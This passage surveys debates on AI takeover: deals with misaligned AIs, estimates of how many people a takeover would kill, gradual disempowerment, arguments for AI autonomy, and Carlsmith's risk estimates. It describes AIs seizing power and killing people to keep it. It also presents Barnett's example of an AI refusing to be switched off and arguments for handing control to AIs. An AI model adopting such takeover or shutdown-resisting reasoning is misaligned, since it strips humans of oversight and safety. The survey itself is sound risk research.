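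### Deals with a single AI

Developers might also make deals with particular AIs long before any law gave AIs rights. A misaligned system that was still fairly weak could admit that it had its own goals, and people could pay it for that information or its help.

Bargaining could fail if an AI doubts that people will keep their side of the deal. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 2% chance of seizing a pot of 100 and would get nothing if it failed. It should accept any certain payment above 2. But if it thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that people will pay, they must offer more than 8, which exceeds the 2 they would lose on average if the AI tried to seize the pot. They would still gain from the deal if they feared losing everything much more than losing 8, or if the AI's confession helped them make later systems safe.

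The commitment problem is mostly that humans may struggle to make credible promises to AIs. *Agenda* asks how an AI could reveal that it is misaligned without people immediately shutting it down. Once it has confessed, people have what they wanted and may see no reason to pay. The AI also can't easily distinguish a real offer from a safety test. A developer could make its promises more believable by publicly keeping its promises to earlier models, or by handing the payment to an independent trustee in advance. Another risk is that individual researchers might make private deals with dangerous systems without their employers' knowledge.

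With a very strong AI, the problem is instead whether people can trust the AI to keep its promise. In the example where the AI offers people 0.1% of the universe, it makes the offer because they still have a small chance of stopping it. Once they stand down, they lose that chance, and the AI no longer has that reason to keep its promise. People could rely on the promise if they could examine the AI and confirm that it would follow through. But if they understood AI systems well enough to do that, they could probably have built one that they didn't need to bargain with.

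## If AIs took control, would that be an existential catastrophe?

If no deal holds and AIs take control of the world against people's wishes, people might all die, or they might survive with no say over what happens next. Extinction is an existential catastrophe by definition. Whether survival without control would also be one depends on what the AIs do with the future and on what makes a future valuable.

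### The price of a little sunlight

The Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose less than a billionth of its energy. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that the AI would lose more from delay. Growing its industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate, so keeping people alive would delay the AI, probably by about a month. If it were trying to settle the universe, that delay would leave it with fewer resources, because distant galaxies are steadily moving out of reach. Even so, Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase the AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth.

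An AI would not have to care about people very much to give up so small a share of its resources for them. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and Christiano points out that people would happily spend more than that on treating fictional characters well. He thinks an AI might easily have an equally weak concern for the civilisation that created it.

Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that Earth's share of sunlight would be worth as much to a superintelligence as $77 is to Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion. Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it. If he paid for everything that cost $77, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion payments.

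Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of their book's online supplement. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. They think an AI would spare this energy only if it preferred the result to everything else it could do with it. If the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would also take some effort. Collectors closer to the Sun than the Earth would orbit faster, so a simple gap would drift out of line, and their waste heat would overheat the Earth unless the AI directed it elsewhere.

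None of this shows that sparing people would take a large share of an AI's resources. Yudkowsky himself says that Arnault could spend $77 on anything he wanted, but that the outcome depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. The two sides agree that a completely indifferent AI would let people die and that a slightly concerned one would have enough resources to save them. They disagree about whether an AI misaligned enough to take over would still have that slight concern.

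Christiano thinks it would be hard to be confident that an AI that took control wouldn't care about people at all, because preferences form in messy ways and people would have been important to the AI throughout its training. Soares answers that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to make improved copies rather than keep the originals. People who preserved a wilderness might similarly redesign its animals so that they no longer suffered.

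This objection is better than the comparison with Arnault, because needing few resources doesn't protect people if the AI prefers a substitute. But an AI might spare people without liking them. Another commenter suggests that an AI trained on human culture might learn a general respect for the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would leave humans alone because they already existed, even though it would never have created them.

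Somebody else might also offer the AI something in return for keeping people alive. People probably couldn't make this trade themselves, since they would have to produce more with the Earth's sunlight than the AI could. But the AI might one day meet aliens who cared about humanity's survival. Christiano also suggests that people in a world where alignment succeeded could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that had really won could not be sure that it wasn't in such a simulation, so it might spare people. Soares finds the reasoning behind such bargains confused. The bargains also seem too fragile to rely on, because they need both a generous outsider and an AI that takes the possibility of a reward seriously.

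### How many people would die?

Even an AI that would spare people after taking control might kill them to secure it. Suppose an AI values human survival at a millionth of everything it could own. It would then give up a billionth of its resources to keep people alive, since it values their survival a thousand times more than that. But if killing everyone would raise its chance of winning from 98% to 99%, it would hold back only if it valued their survival at more than about 1% of everything. Slight concern for people would therefore protect them much better from the AI's use of resources after it wins than from its efforts to win.

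Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates probabilities for these considerations in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He assumes that misaligned AIs have seized practically all power, other than through deals they go on to honour. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that such a small motive would not be enough. This gives people a roughly 70% chance of surviving the AIs' industrial growth because of that motive alone. He adjusts the figure slightly because the AIs might care a lot about keeping people alive, or might not want rapid growth.

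AIs might fail to act on a small motive for several reasons. They might be so impatient that a month's delay seemed like a great loss, although impatient AIs would also gain less from taking over and be readier to accept a deal. They might be in an industrial race with one another in which none could risk slowing down. Or they might never get around to it, as people often neglect things they care about only slightly.

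| How people might die | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| The AIs' industry makes the Earth uninhabitable | 25% | 15% |
| The AIs want to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them | 8% | 4% |
| The AIs kill people to gain or keep power | No estimate, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The last row assumes that industry has not already caused extinction. Altogether, Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance that a takeover would kill everyone within 300 years. If it didn't, he expects it to kill about 35% of people, which makes the expected death toll roughly half of humanity. In an earlier comment, he put the chance of literal extinction at about a third, but he later lowered it. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort", and there is no record of past takeovers to check such numbers against.

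Christiano similarly estimates about a 50% chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths. He thinks war between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Growing a few days faster would barely change the total resources AIs could eventually get, but it could decide which AI wins, so an AI at war might strip the Earth even if it would rather not. A balance of power that protected people's property in peacetime could therefore lead to their deaths if it broke down. Soares gives this danger less weight because he expects one AI to gain a large lead and end any conflict quickly.

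A reader of Greenblatt's notes accepts most of his framework but gives only a 10–15% chance, compared with Greenblatt's 85%, that the AIs would care about people even a little. The reader thinks developers who could make an AI value real people would probably have prevented the takeover too. If they had only partly succeeded, the AI would be more likely to fill computers with crude simulated humans who praised its work all day. Using 15% instead of 85% would make death from industrial growth the most likely outcome, so most of the disagreement about extinction comes from this one guess.

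Humans could also survive in grim conditions. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a very weak motive to keep humans alive might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. He counts the scanning as death unless people would accept it on reflection. Preserving the whole Earth would take more resources than either option, but he still expects it to take less than a billionth of what the AIs would have.

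### Keeping the Earth and losing the galaxy

Bales left open whether people would be disempowered if they kept a flourishing Earth while AIs took the rest of the galaxy. Life in such a world might be very good. The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligence that decided to keep humanity would have no reason to do it badly. Within the resources it set aside for them, people could live as well as physics allows. They could also make their own decisions, as they do now even though physical laws govern every detail of the world.

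That would be a great improvement on anyone's present life. But the galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, and people would have less than a billionth of a billionth of their light. If the value of the future depends on how much of the universe somebody uses well, and the AIs did nothing worthwhile with their part, humanity would have lost almost everything it could have achieved. If the AIs used their part as well as people would have, almost nothing of value would be lost. If the value of the future depends instead on whether people now alive and their descendants have good lives, the distant stars may not matter much.

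Soares thinks it matters little whether people die or survive on a spare asteroid, compared with what happens to the rest of the universe. A commenter objects that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Anyone who warns of death should therefore mean it literally. The phrase "existential catastrophe" covers both outcomes, so calling a takeover one leaves open whether people would survive it.

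Carlsmith's last premise is that the permanent and unintended disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. He gives this a 95% probability if the earlier premises are true, but says he hasn't thought about it very much.

Carlsmith considers several reasons for optimism about a future that misaligned AIs would create. He rejects the idea that all sufficiently intelligent minds might come to share the same goals because those goals are right, since he thinks greater intelligence does not by itself change an agent's goals. He finds it harder to assess whether intelligent agents might converge on cooperation because it benefits them, but notes that intelligent people have committed many atrocities, and that AIs much stronger than people would have less to gain from being nice to them. The other reasons he considers are that the AIs might be conscious and happy, or might share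 some human values.

Carlsmith does not think humans have a deep right to rule AIs. AIs may deserve moral concern and even political rights, and sharing power with them may be the right choice. But he wants people to make that choice deliberately, once they understand what is at stake, rather than have it forced on them by systems they no longer control. There is good reason to expect a forced takeover to go badly, because nobody would have checked the AIs' values beforehand, though it could still go well by luck.

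### What would an AI civilisation be worth?

Barnett thinks humans could lose power in very different ways, only some of which are bad. In a comment on Dung's paper, he contrasts a world where humans get less than 1% of all income but live well with one where AIs keep them poor and oppressed. He considers the first acceptable and more or less the default outcome. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, he calls it peaceful disempowerment. Humans would lose most of their share of wealth, status and decision-making, but AIs would not attack them, steal their property or overheat their planet.

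Barnett's historical example is the landowning aristocracy, which dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution and had become a minor force within a century or two. But many aristocrats invested in industry and grew richer, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. Barnett borrowed the example from *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), which uses it as a warning. Factories paid much better than land and could grow much faster, so their owners soon overtook the landowners. Similarly, people who own most of today's capital may not own the AI systems and computing power that matter later.

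Aristocrats could lose their dominance and stay comfortable partly because they needed the same food, air and public order as everyone else. An AI economy would not automatically supply these. The example therefore supports the claim that a group can lose power without suffering, but not the claim that humans would fare as well.

One reader also doubts that AIs would grow rich the way Barnett's comparison suggests. Ordinary people overtook the aristocracy by earning wages, but AIs would probably earn no more than it cost to run them, and humans would start out owning everything. Barnett replies that AIs might become independent in other ways. For example, an AI built to serve a billionaire might keep pursuing what it believed the billionaire wanted after the billionaire died, and refuse to let anyone switch it off.

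Barnett argues that it shouldn't matter morally whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. We let children grow up, become powerful and shape the world, so we would need a good reason to deny this to an AI with an equally sophisticated mind. He asks us to imagine parents who genetically engineered a child to exist only to serve them, and who rewrote the child's preferences if it developed any of its own. Most people would be horrified, yet he thinks researchers talk about alignment in much the same way.

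Barnett expects advanced AIs to have goals as varied and complex as people's, contrary to the common reply that children grow up to value worthwhile things while AIs might value only paperclips. He also thinks they would probably be conscious. Consciousness seems widespread among animals, which suggests that it is useful, and an AI that has to perceive the world and plan far ahead may need similar abilities. He leans towards the view that a being's moral status depends on whether it has meaningful preferences, not on whether it feels pleasure and pain as we do.

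Yudkowsky and Soares partly share this outlook. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they say they care about minds of every kind and would like humanity to build superintelligence one day. But they object to people who would accept replacement by whatever machine comes first. The reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton, for instance, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone and took our place.

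They expect that outcome to be bad even by standards that don't favor humans. A superintelligence might not be conscious, and even a conscious one might not want to fill the universe with other happy minds. Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an AI burns every living thing for fuel, including alien children around other stars, and uses the energy to stage puppet shows that satisfy some odd drives from its training. The AI has no feelings and has taken itself apart to save resources, so nobody watches. The shows are extremely complex because the puppets never say the same thing twice, but that complexity doesn't make them any better.

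The parable is a fair reply to the hope that complex goals would be enough to make an AI's future valuable. It doesn't show that a future without value is likely, because the AI in it is assumed to be unconscious and to care about nobody. The disagreement is also partly about ethics. An unconscious AI that got what it wanted might have achieved something of value if satisfied preferences are valuable in themselves, but not if only conscious experience matters.

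Barnett's argument is strongest for AIs that already exist and have preferences that people could frustrate. Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly concerned with which AIs to create. They compare creating AIs to planting seeds that will grow in ways nobody controls. Someone who thinks AIs deserve freedom has an additional reason to be careful about which ones to create, because rewriting a free mind to correct a mistake would be wrong. Barnett's argument for a peaceful transfer of wealth does not justify a violent takeover, and Barnett doesn't claim it does.

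*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a blog post, argues that the best future is one where humans no longer make most of the important decisions, because AIs could be wiser, kinder and faster than people, and more willing to act on good moral arguments. People who stay in charge might waste nearly all of the future's value. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that if nobody steers the future by a moral theory, it would have less than a hundredth of the value of the best one. If that is right, we can't judge a takeover only against an ideal human future, because people might not have created one.

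Bentham's Bulldog would hand over power only to AIs that had passed demanding tests. They would need to be aligned, good at philosophy, consistent, open to changing their values and already successful at running smaller things. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests a compromise in which current human values govern the nearby part of space and AIs decide how to do the most good with the rest. That would look much like humans keeping the Earth while AIs held the galaxy, except that people would have agreed to it and would have some evidence about what the AIs would do.

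Bentham's Bulldog compares this to electing a government, since voters also hand over power to people they hope will decide well. But voters can take that power back at the next election. People might never be able to take it back from AIs far more capable than themselves, so the tests would have to be right the first time.

### Losing control without a takeover

Humanity could also lose power to AIs that don't seek it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen through ordinary competition, without a sudden jump in AI abilities or a coordinated betrayal.

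They start by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, and offer two explanations. First, people steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Second, the systems can't work without people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Most people have money because companies need their work, and companies make what people want because people have money to spend.

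Governments also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even dictators have reasons to educate their citizens and keep them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this need helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. Even harmful ideologies have been limited in how much they could hurt their followers, because an ideology that destroyed its followers would have nobody left to spread it.

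AI could remove companies' and governments' dependence on people one step at a time. A company that lets AIs make its decisions may be faster and cheaper than one that waits for human approval, so cautious companies either do the same or lose customers. As wages disappear, people have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what people need. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies instead of workers has less reason to listen to voters. People who expect AI to replace them stop learning the skills they would need to compete, which gives employers even more reason to replace them.

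People might try to use one system to fix another, for instance by voting for laws that protect human jobs. But companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on lobbying and influencing public opinion, and the resulting laws then help them grow further. Strikes and rebellions also become less effective when AIs can replace workers and soldiers.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the world. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce more art and share it more widely than before but have little influence over the countries around them. In the absolute case, people can no longer meet their basic needs. AI businesses might outbid them for land and energy, making food unaffordable even while entertainment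 was almost free. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction.

This account doesn't require a misaligned AI. Each system could do exactly what its owner asked, and the company that owned it might only be trying to survive. Perfect obedience could even speed up the process by making AI easier to trust with decisions. Companies and governments seek money and influence because these help them compete, which is something like instrumental convergence. But it applies to human institutions, and teaching AIs not to seek power would not stop it.

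The most obvious reply is that people would notice and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for treating technology as a force that society merely undergoes. In their account, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and people drift towards disaster without serious opposition. Historically, workers have organised, governments have changed course, and trends have reversed. In discussing how people might correct AI failures, Carlsmith notes that accidents led countries to cut back on nuclear power and that ethical objections have largely prevented human cloning.

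Kulveit and colleagues expect that the pressures that replace people will also weaken people's resistance. The examples of nuclear power and cloning don't fully answer this, because neither technology took away the protesters' jobs, votes or influence. A country that gave up advanced AI might also lose far more to its competitors than one that gave up cloning. Resistance is most likely to work early, when strikes and elections still matter, but the benefits of AI may be more obvious then than the loss of control.

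Others might accept the prediction but deny that the outcome would be a catastrophe. Barnett would find relative disempowerment acceptable if people stayed rich and safe. Kulveit and colleagues call it an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fall, because people could no longer direct the world's resources to ends they chose. They imagine an economy that spends almost everything on calculations no human understands or cares about. Whether that would be a waste depends on whether anyone benefits from the calculations, just as the value of an AI-run galaxy depends on what the AIs do with it. But people with a tiny share of the world's resources would have little protection if their relative disempowerment started to become absolute.

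Jedlička's criticism also leaves some cause for concern. Jedlička argues that some of the most serious disruption may come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI, and not only from the AI itself. People act on what they expect, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If enough people came to expect that AI would leave them powerless, they might force governments to slow it down. They might also turn on one another over who would win and lose.

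## Is catastrophe the default outcome?

An AI takeover would probably be a catastrophe, but that doesn't establish how likely one is. Many writers say that catastrophe is the "default outcome" of building very capable AI. The phrase can mean at least four things.

| Meaning of "default" | The claim about AI | An everyday comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No precautions | Catastrophe will follow if nobody tries to prevent it | Surgery with dirty instruments often causes infection, but most surgery today does not |
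| Most possible goals | An AI with a goal drawn at random would probably cause a catastrophe | Most strings of letters are not words, but most strings that people type are |
| Most successful plans | A plan drawn at random from those that achieve some enormous feat would probably cause a catastrophe | Most possible routes to the corner shop are absurdly long, but nobody takes them |
| Forecast | Given everything people will actually do, catastrophe is more likely than not | The weather forecast gives a 70% chance of rain |

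Only a forecast is a claim about what will probably happen. Each of the other claims could be true even if catastrophe were very unlikely, because people take precautions and don't choose goals or plans at random.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that an AI with a decisive strategic advantage would by default cause a catastrophe. He needs to show only that this would happen without precautions, and he goes on to discuss at length how to prevent it. He reasons that a very wide range of goals favour acquiring resources, so designers who take no special care over an AI's goals should expect trouble.

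Yudkowsky and Soares need to predict what would happen if somebody built superintelligence with anything like today's techniques. Those techniques include safety training, so it isn't enough to show what would happen if nobody tried to make the AI safe. They don't have to claim that catastrophe is likely overall, because people might decide not to build superintelligence.

Carlsmith's argument doesn't require catastrophe to be the default in any of these senses. He expects capable planning agents to have an incentive to gain power "by default", but he treats the later steps to catastrophe as separate and uncertain. He concludes that the risk is "disturbingly substantive", which could be true of a 5% risk.

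### A plan drawn at random

Rob Bensinger argues in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a 2023 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that carrying out a randomly chosen plan for some superhumanly ambitious feat would very probably kill everyone. One such feat is inventing software that runs a copy of a human brain at high speed. The plan is drawn from all those in some formal language that would achieve the feat, with shorter plans more likely to be drawn than longer ones.

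Bensinger's reasons are partly about how difficult the task is. A successful plan will usually involve gaining knowledge and technology that could be used for many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes gathering as many resources as possible and eliminating threats, and people are both a resource and a threat. He accepts that some successful plans would be harmless, but thinks the vast majority would not be.

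Suppose, for illustration, that only 1% of the plans aimed at the feat seize resources on a huge scale. These plans succeed one time in a thousand, while the rest succeed one time in a million. About 91% of the successful plans would then be ones that seize resources. A plan that works is therefore far more likely to be dangerous than a plan picked at random.

Bensinger infers that the danger is "in the task itself" and not in any special feature of the agent. Turner replied in 2026 that this can't be right. He points out that instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, whereas Bensinger's claim is about most plans that succeed at something hard. Turner argues that we can't predict what an AI will do from either claim without also assuming something about its psychology, by which he means anything that affects how it chooses its next action.

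Drawing plans at random is one such assumption. An AI that dislikes lying will settle on different plans from one that hates people, even if they have the same task. Suppose the AI in the example is so averse to seizing resources that it considers doing so only one time in a million, instead of one time in a hundred. Then only about 0.1% of its successful plans will be dangerous, but it will also succeed only about one-eleventh as often.

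Turner calls this loss of success the alignment tax. Its size depends on the world, but an AI's psychology determines whether the AI accepts that loss. If safe plans are easy to find, any danger comes from the AI, whereas the danger is in the task itself if it has no safe solution, as with torturing everyone forever.

Turner thinks a weaker conjecture might still hold, namely that training an AI hard for success tends to give it a psychology that selects dangerous plans, largely because so many successful plans are unsafe.

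One reader answered him with an example from physics. Suppose an open sliding door connects two equal containers of gas. Somebody who closes the door will not trap more than 55% of the gas on the left, because hardly any arrangements of the particles are that uneven. In principle, a machine could track the particles and move the door fast enough to let them through in only one direction, but the explanation still holds for a person simply closing the door. Similarly, the number of dangerous plans might explain why real AI projects would go badly, even if a different kind of AI could have avoided those plans. The reader took no firm position on whether the number of plans does explain this.

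The gas example shows that counting can be useful, but counting works there because nobody is sorting the particles. AI developers try to sort good behaviour from bad, so we need to know how well they can do it.

### How precisely does training choose goals?

The researcher Ben Garfinkel offers a different analogy in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Most ways of arranging a car's parts do not make a car. We can infer almost nothing from this about what a car factory will produce, because the workers don't arrange the parts at random.

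A commenter on *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* defends the older arguments by asking why it matters that an AI won't be a random draw from all possible goals. Garfinkel's analogy suggests that it matters because counting possible results, though a good guide to a process that ignores whether results are good or bad, is a poor guide to one that people have designed to produce good results.

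Defenders reply that AI training is much less precise than a car factory. Engineers design each part of a car, and they soon find out if it doesn't run. AI developers mostly reward behaviour, and they can't directly choose the goals that produce it. An AI with the wrong goal might behave perfectly in every test. Bensinger notes in the MIRI essay that developers also can't train a system on real examples of it killing people, because they can't let it kill anyone.

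Bensinger therefore expects current methods to produce something closer to a random plan than to the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans. He says the same of systems that learn by imitating people, if they ever become capable of such feats. He argues that a program can predict humans without being human, just as it can predict clouds without being a cloud.

This is a good reason to expect training to miss its target, but it gives little reason to expect the resulting goals to be random. A car factory that couldn't inspect its engines would produce many bad cars, but nearly all of them would still be recognisable as cars. To justify a confident forecast of catastrophe, defenders would have to show that most of the goals training is likely to produce are deadly, and those goals are a much smaller and more unusual set than all possible goals.

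The argument from counting possible goals also depends on what kind of agent the AI is. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* points out that "goal-directed" is a vague term. Companies may want systems that are goal-directed enough to finish a project, but it is unclear whether that degree of goal-directedness is the same as the zealous drive to control the universe that would make most possible goals very bad.

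### How wrong would the goals have to be?

Thorstad accepts that training will probably leave AI goals somewhat wrong, and that developers may not notice. But he denies that such an AI would be indifferent to disempowering humanity.

Suppose a decent person would count the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 1,000 points, and a takeover would gain an AI 10 points of other things it wants. An AI that gave the loss only a tenth of its proper weight would still count it as 100 points, so it would leave people in charge. A takeover would look worthwhile only if the AI undervalued the loss by a factor of more than 100.

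But a small error can have large effects if the AI's goal has no upper limit. Thorstad gives the example of an AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. If it overvalued each cup by a thousandth of a point and ran the world, it could make eight billion people each drink a thousand extra cups a year. The error would be worth 8 billion points a year, far more than 1,000. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment "rapid swamping" and thinks nobody has given good reason to expect it. His distinction between slight and severe misalignment is most reassuring if AI goals are narrow, or if extra cups of tea soon stop mattering to the AI.

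He also discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives every living person tumours, because this is the fastest way to test treatments. Thorstad replies that a superintelligent system would hardly have such a primitive understanding of instructions. He gave the same aim to the language model GPT-4o and asked whether it would infect everyone. It said no, and explained that the purpose was to save lives and reduce suffering. This is good evidence that the model understood the purpose of the request. It is weaker evidence about how a much more powerful system would act. (How models behave when a test gives them the opportunity to misbehave is a separate matter.)

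Yudkowsky also doesn't think an AI has to be perfect to be safe. In *AGI Ruin*, he says that he isn't talking about ideal goals or provable alignment when he calls alignment "lethally difficult". So he and Thorstad could agree that an AI with a slight fondness for green tea wouldn't necessarily kill anyone. They disagree about how close developers are likely to get to giving an AI decent goals.

### Carlsmith's estimate

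One way to forecast catastrophe is to estimate the probability of each step separately. In 2021, Carlsmith gave a rough probability for each of his six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these probabilities gives his estimate of the chance that all six premises will hold by 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far | A reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 65% | AI may progress too slowly |
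| Incentives | 80% | 52% | Specialised systems that don't make strategic plans may do most of the work |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% | Training against visible power-seeking may go a long way |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 13.5% | Smaller accidents may alert people in time |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | A trillion dollars of damage equals only about six Hurricane Katrinas |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The resulting future may still be valuable |

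The result is about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%.

He warns readers not to take the numbers too seriously. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The two premises to which he assigned 40% are particularly open to dispute, and changing them has a large effect on the result.

| Change to Carlsmith's numbers | Chance of catastrophe |
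|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Alignment difficulty goes from 40% to 90% | 11.6% |
| Disempowerment goes from 40% to 90% | 11.6% |
| Both go to 90% | 26.0% |
| Both go to 90%, and possibility and incentives are certain | 50.0% |

Raising only the estimate of alignment's difficulty more than doubles the risk but leaves it far below 50%. However, people who came to think alignment was that difficult would probably change other estimates too. They would expect more of the deployed systems to seek power, and they might have less hope of using some AIs to restrain others.

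Carlsmith raises a related worry about his method. People find it hard to imagine fully accepting the earlier premises when they judge a later one, so they may treat the steps as more independent than they are. They may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, in which case every added premise lowers the answer. Yudkowsky calls this sort of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. As a check, Carlsmith compressed the argument into three premises and gave them 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%, although he admits he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

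Catastrophe could also happen even if some of the six premises are false. For instance, someone might accidentally release a dangerous system that didn't look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast assumes that somebody has built superintelligence, so it takes the first two premises as given. To be 95% confident of catastrophe by this method, one would have to assign each of the other four premises a probability of almost 99%. But they reject the idea that catastrophe requires a long series of conditions to all hold. Soares has argued that many paths lead to disaster for every path that leads to a good future, so in his view many things must go right for humanity to survive.

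### Starting from survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, also ask how humanity might survive, but they think one success could be enough. They begin with the simple argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. By "destroy" they mean extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their own lives. They don't count a world where AIs hold political control but leave people a good deal of personal freedom.

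Humanity survives if either premise is false, and they describe four ways this could happen:

- Technical plateau: building such powerful AI proves too difficult.
- Cultural plateau: people ban the research.
- Alignment: powerful AIs exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: some AIs would destroy humanity, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

The four layers have different weaknesses, and disaster happens only if all of them fail. To find the chance of destruction, we multiply the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each layer has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 6.25%. The risk rises to about 66% if each has a 10% chance of working, and falls to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance.

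Cappelen and colleagues think that 90% for every layer is unreasonably optimistic, and that the risk is at least about 5%. Even someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving us must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work to put the risk below 5%. They doubt oversight partly because it has to work for thousands of years. A one-in-a-thousand risk each year leaves only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years.

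They are also doubtful about bans, because each country and company wants the benefits of AI and fears that its rivals will continue. A frightening accident might change this. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest in a published reply that mass unemployment from rapid automation could also create support for a ban. In their response to critics, Cappelen and colleagues say that protests against automation have usually caused delays at most. The Luddites failed to stop textile machines in England, although a New Jersey law that grew out of worries about automation still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol.

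### Does conflict lead to destruction?

The alignment story depends most directly on instrumental convergence. For Cappelen and colleagues, it is enough that AIs have no wish to destroy humanity, even as a means to something else. The AIs needn't be morally perfect, and might lack that wish because they care only about obscure mathematics.

Still, the three philosophers see several obstacles. Companies will build AI workers to help them beat their competitors, so AIs will have goals that conflict with some people's goals. AIs will also have reason to compete with people for scarce resources and control, as the convergence thesis predicts. If some AIs left people alone, for example by flying off into space, developers would build others that were easier to exploit. The philosophers also doubt that the main training method in the paper, which adjusts a model towards answers that human raters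 prefer, would reliably protect humanity in the long run.

Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, replies that conflict does not entail destruction. Countries also make long-term plans that benefit some people over others, and they often come into conflict. Nobody would conclude from this alone that an extremely powerful country would destroy humanity. We would first want to know how the country might do so, which weapons it would use and what sort of people would control them.

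Like Thorstad, Svarc finds the convergence thesis too weak to support the conclusion, because AIs that want power might also want to avoid violence, defer to people or follow certain procedures. To undermine the alignment story, Cappelen and colleagues would need a much stronger claim, which Svarc calls Instrumental Power Risk. This is the claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI's best chance of getting everything it wants is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity. It resembles the Catastrophic Goal Pursuit that Thorstad rejects, but it explicitly compares pursuing power with the AI's other options.

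The argument about developers can also support the opposite conclusion. Svarc points out that if companies have a reason to replace AIs that ignore people, they have a much stronger reason not to build AIs that want to destroy people.

Cappelen and colleagues agree that an AI might want power without wanting it enough to exterminate anyone, but they doubt that countries are a good comparison. Peace between countries relies on deterrence, which works only between powers of roughly similar strength, and people might be unable to deter a superintelligence. Countries could also cause an extinction-level disaster at some point in the next few thousand years.

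Cappelen and colleagues add that convergence is more dangerous if people treat AIs badly, for example by constantly replacing them and taking everything they produce. They split this risk into three probabilities: that an AI seeks power and self-preservation, that people treat it very badly, and that catastrophe follows if both happen. If each were 50%, the combined risk would be 12.5%, which alone would bring the chance of successful alignment below the strong optimist's 90%.

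The two sides are partly defending different claims. Svarc shows that conflicting goals and instrumental convergence don't make destruction the expected result. Cappelen and colleagues need only a modest chance of destruction for their argument, and they also cite misbehaviour in tests of recent models as evidence that alignment could fail. Their estimate of the total risk depends heavily on how likely that failure is. If the other three layers each have a 50% chance of working, raising alignment's chance from 50% to 90% cuts the risk of destruction from 6.25% to 1.25%.

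### Who has to prove their case?

"Default" can also mean the view we should accept until someone refutes it. Cappelen and colleagues hope their method will put the burden of proof on optimists, who would have to explain how humanity will survive. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, describes the method as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for ways humanity might survive. This can reveal unexamined hopes, but assuming catastrophe for the sake of a calculation is not evidence that it will happen.

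In another reply, Dung draws the more balanced lesson that neither side may treat its view as true until proven otherwise, because arguments for both doom and survival face serious difficulties. He also points out that the survival method overestimates the risk if it leaves out a way to survive. For example, there might be many superhuman AIs, most of them misaligned and beyond human control, that stop one another from taking over. This doesn't fit the definition of oversight, because humans aren't doing the detecting and disabling.

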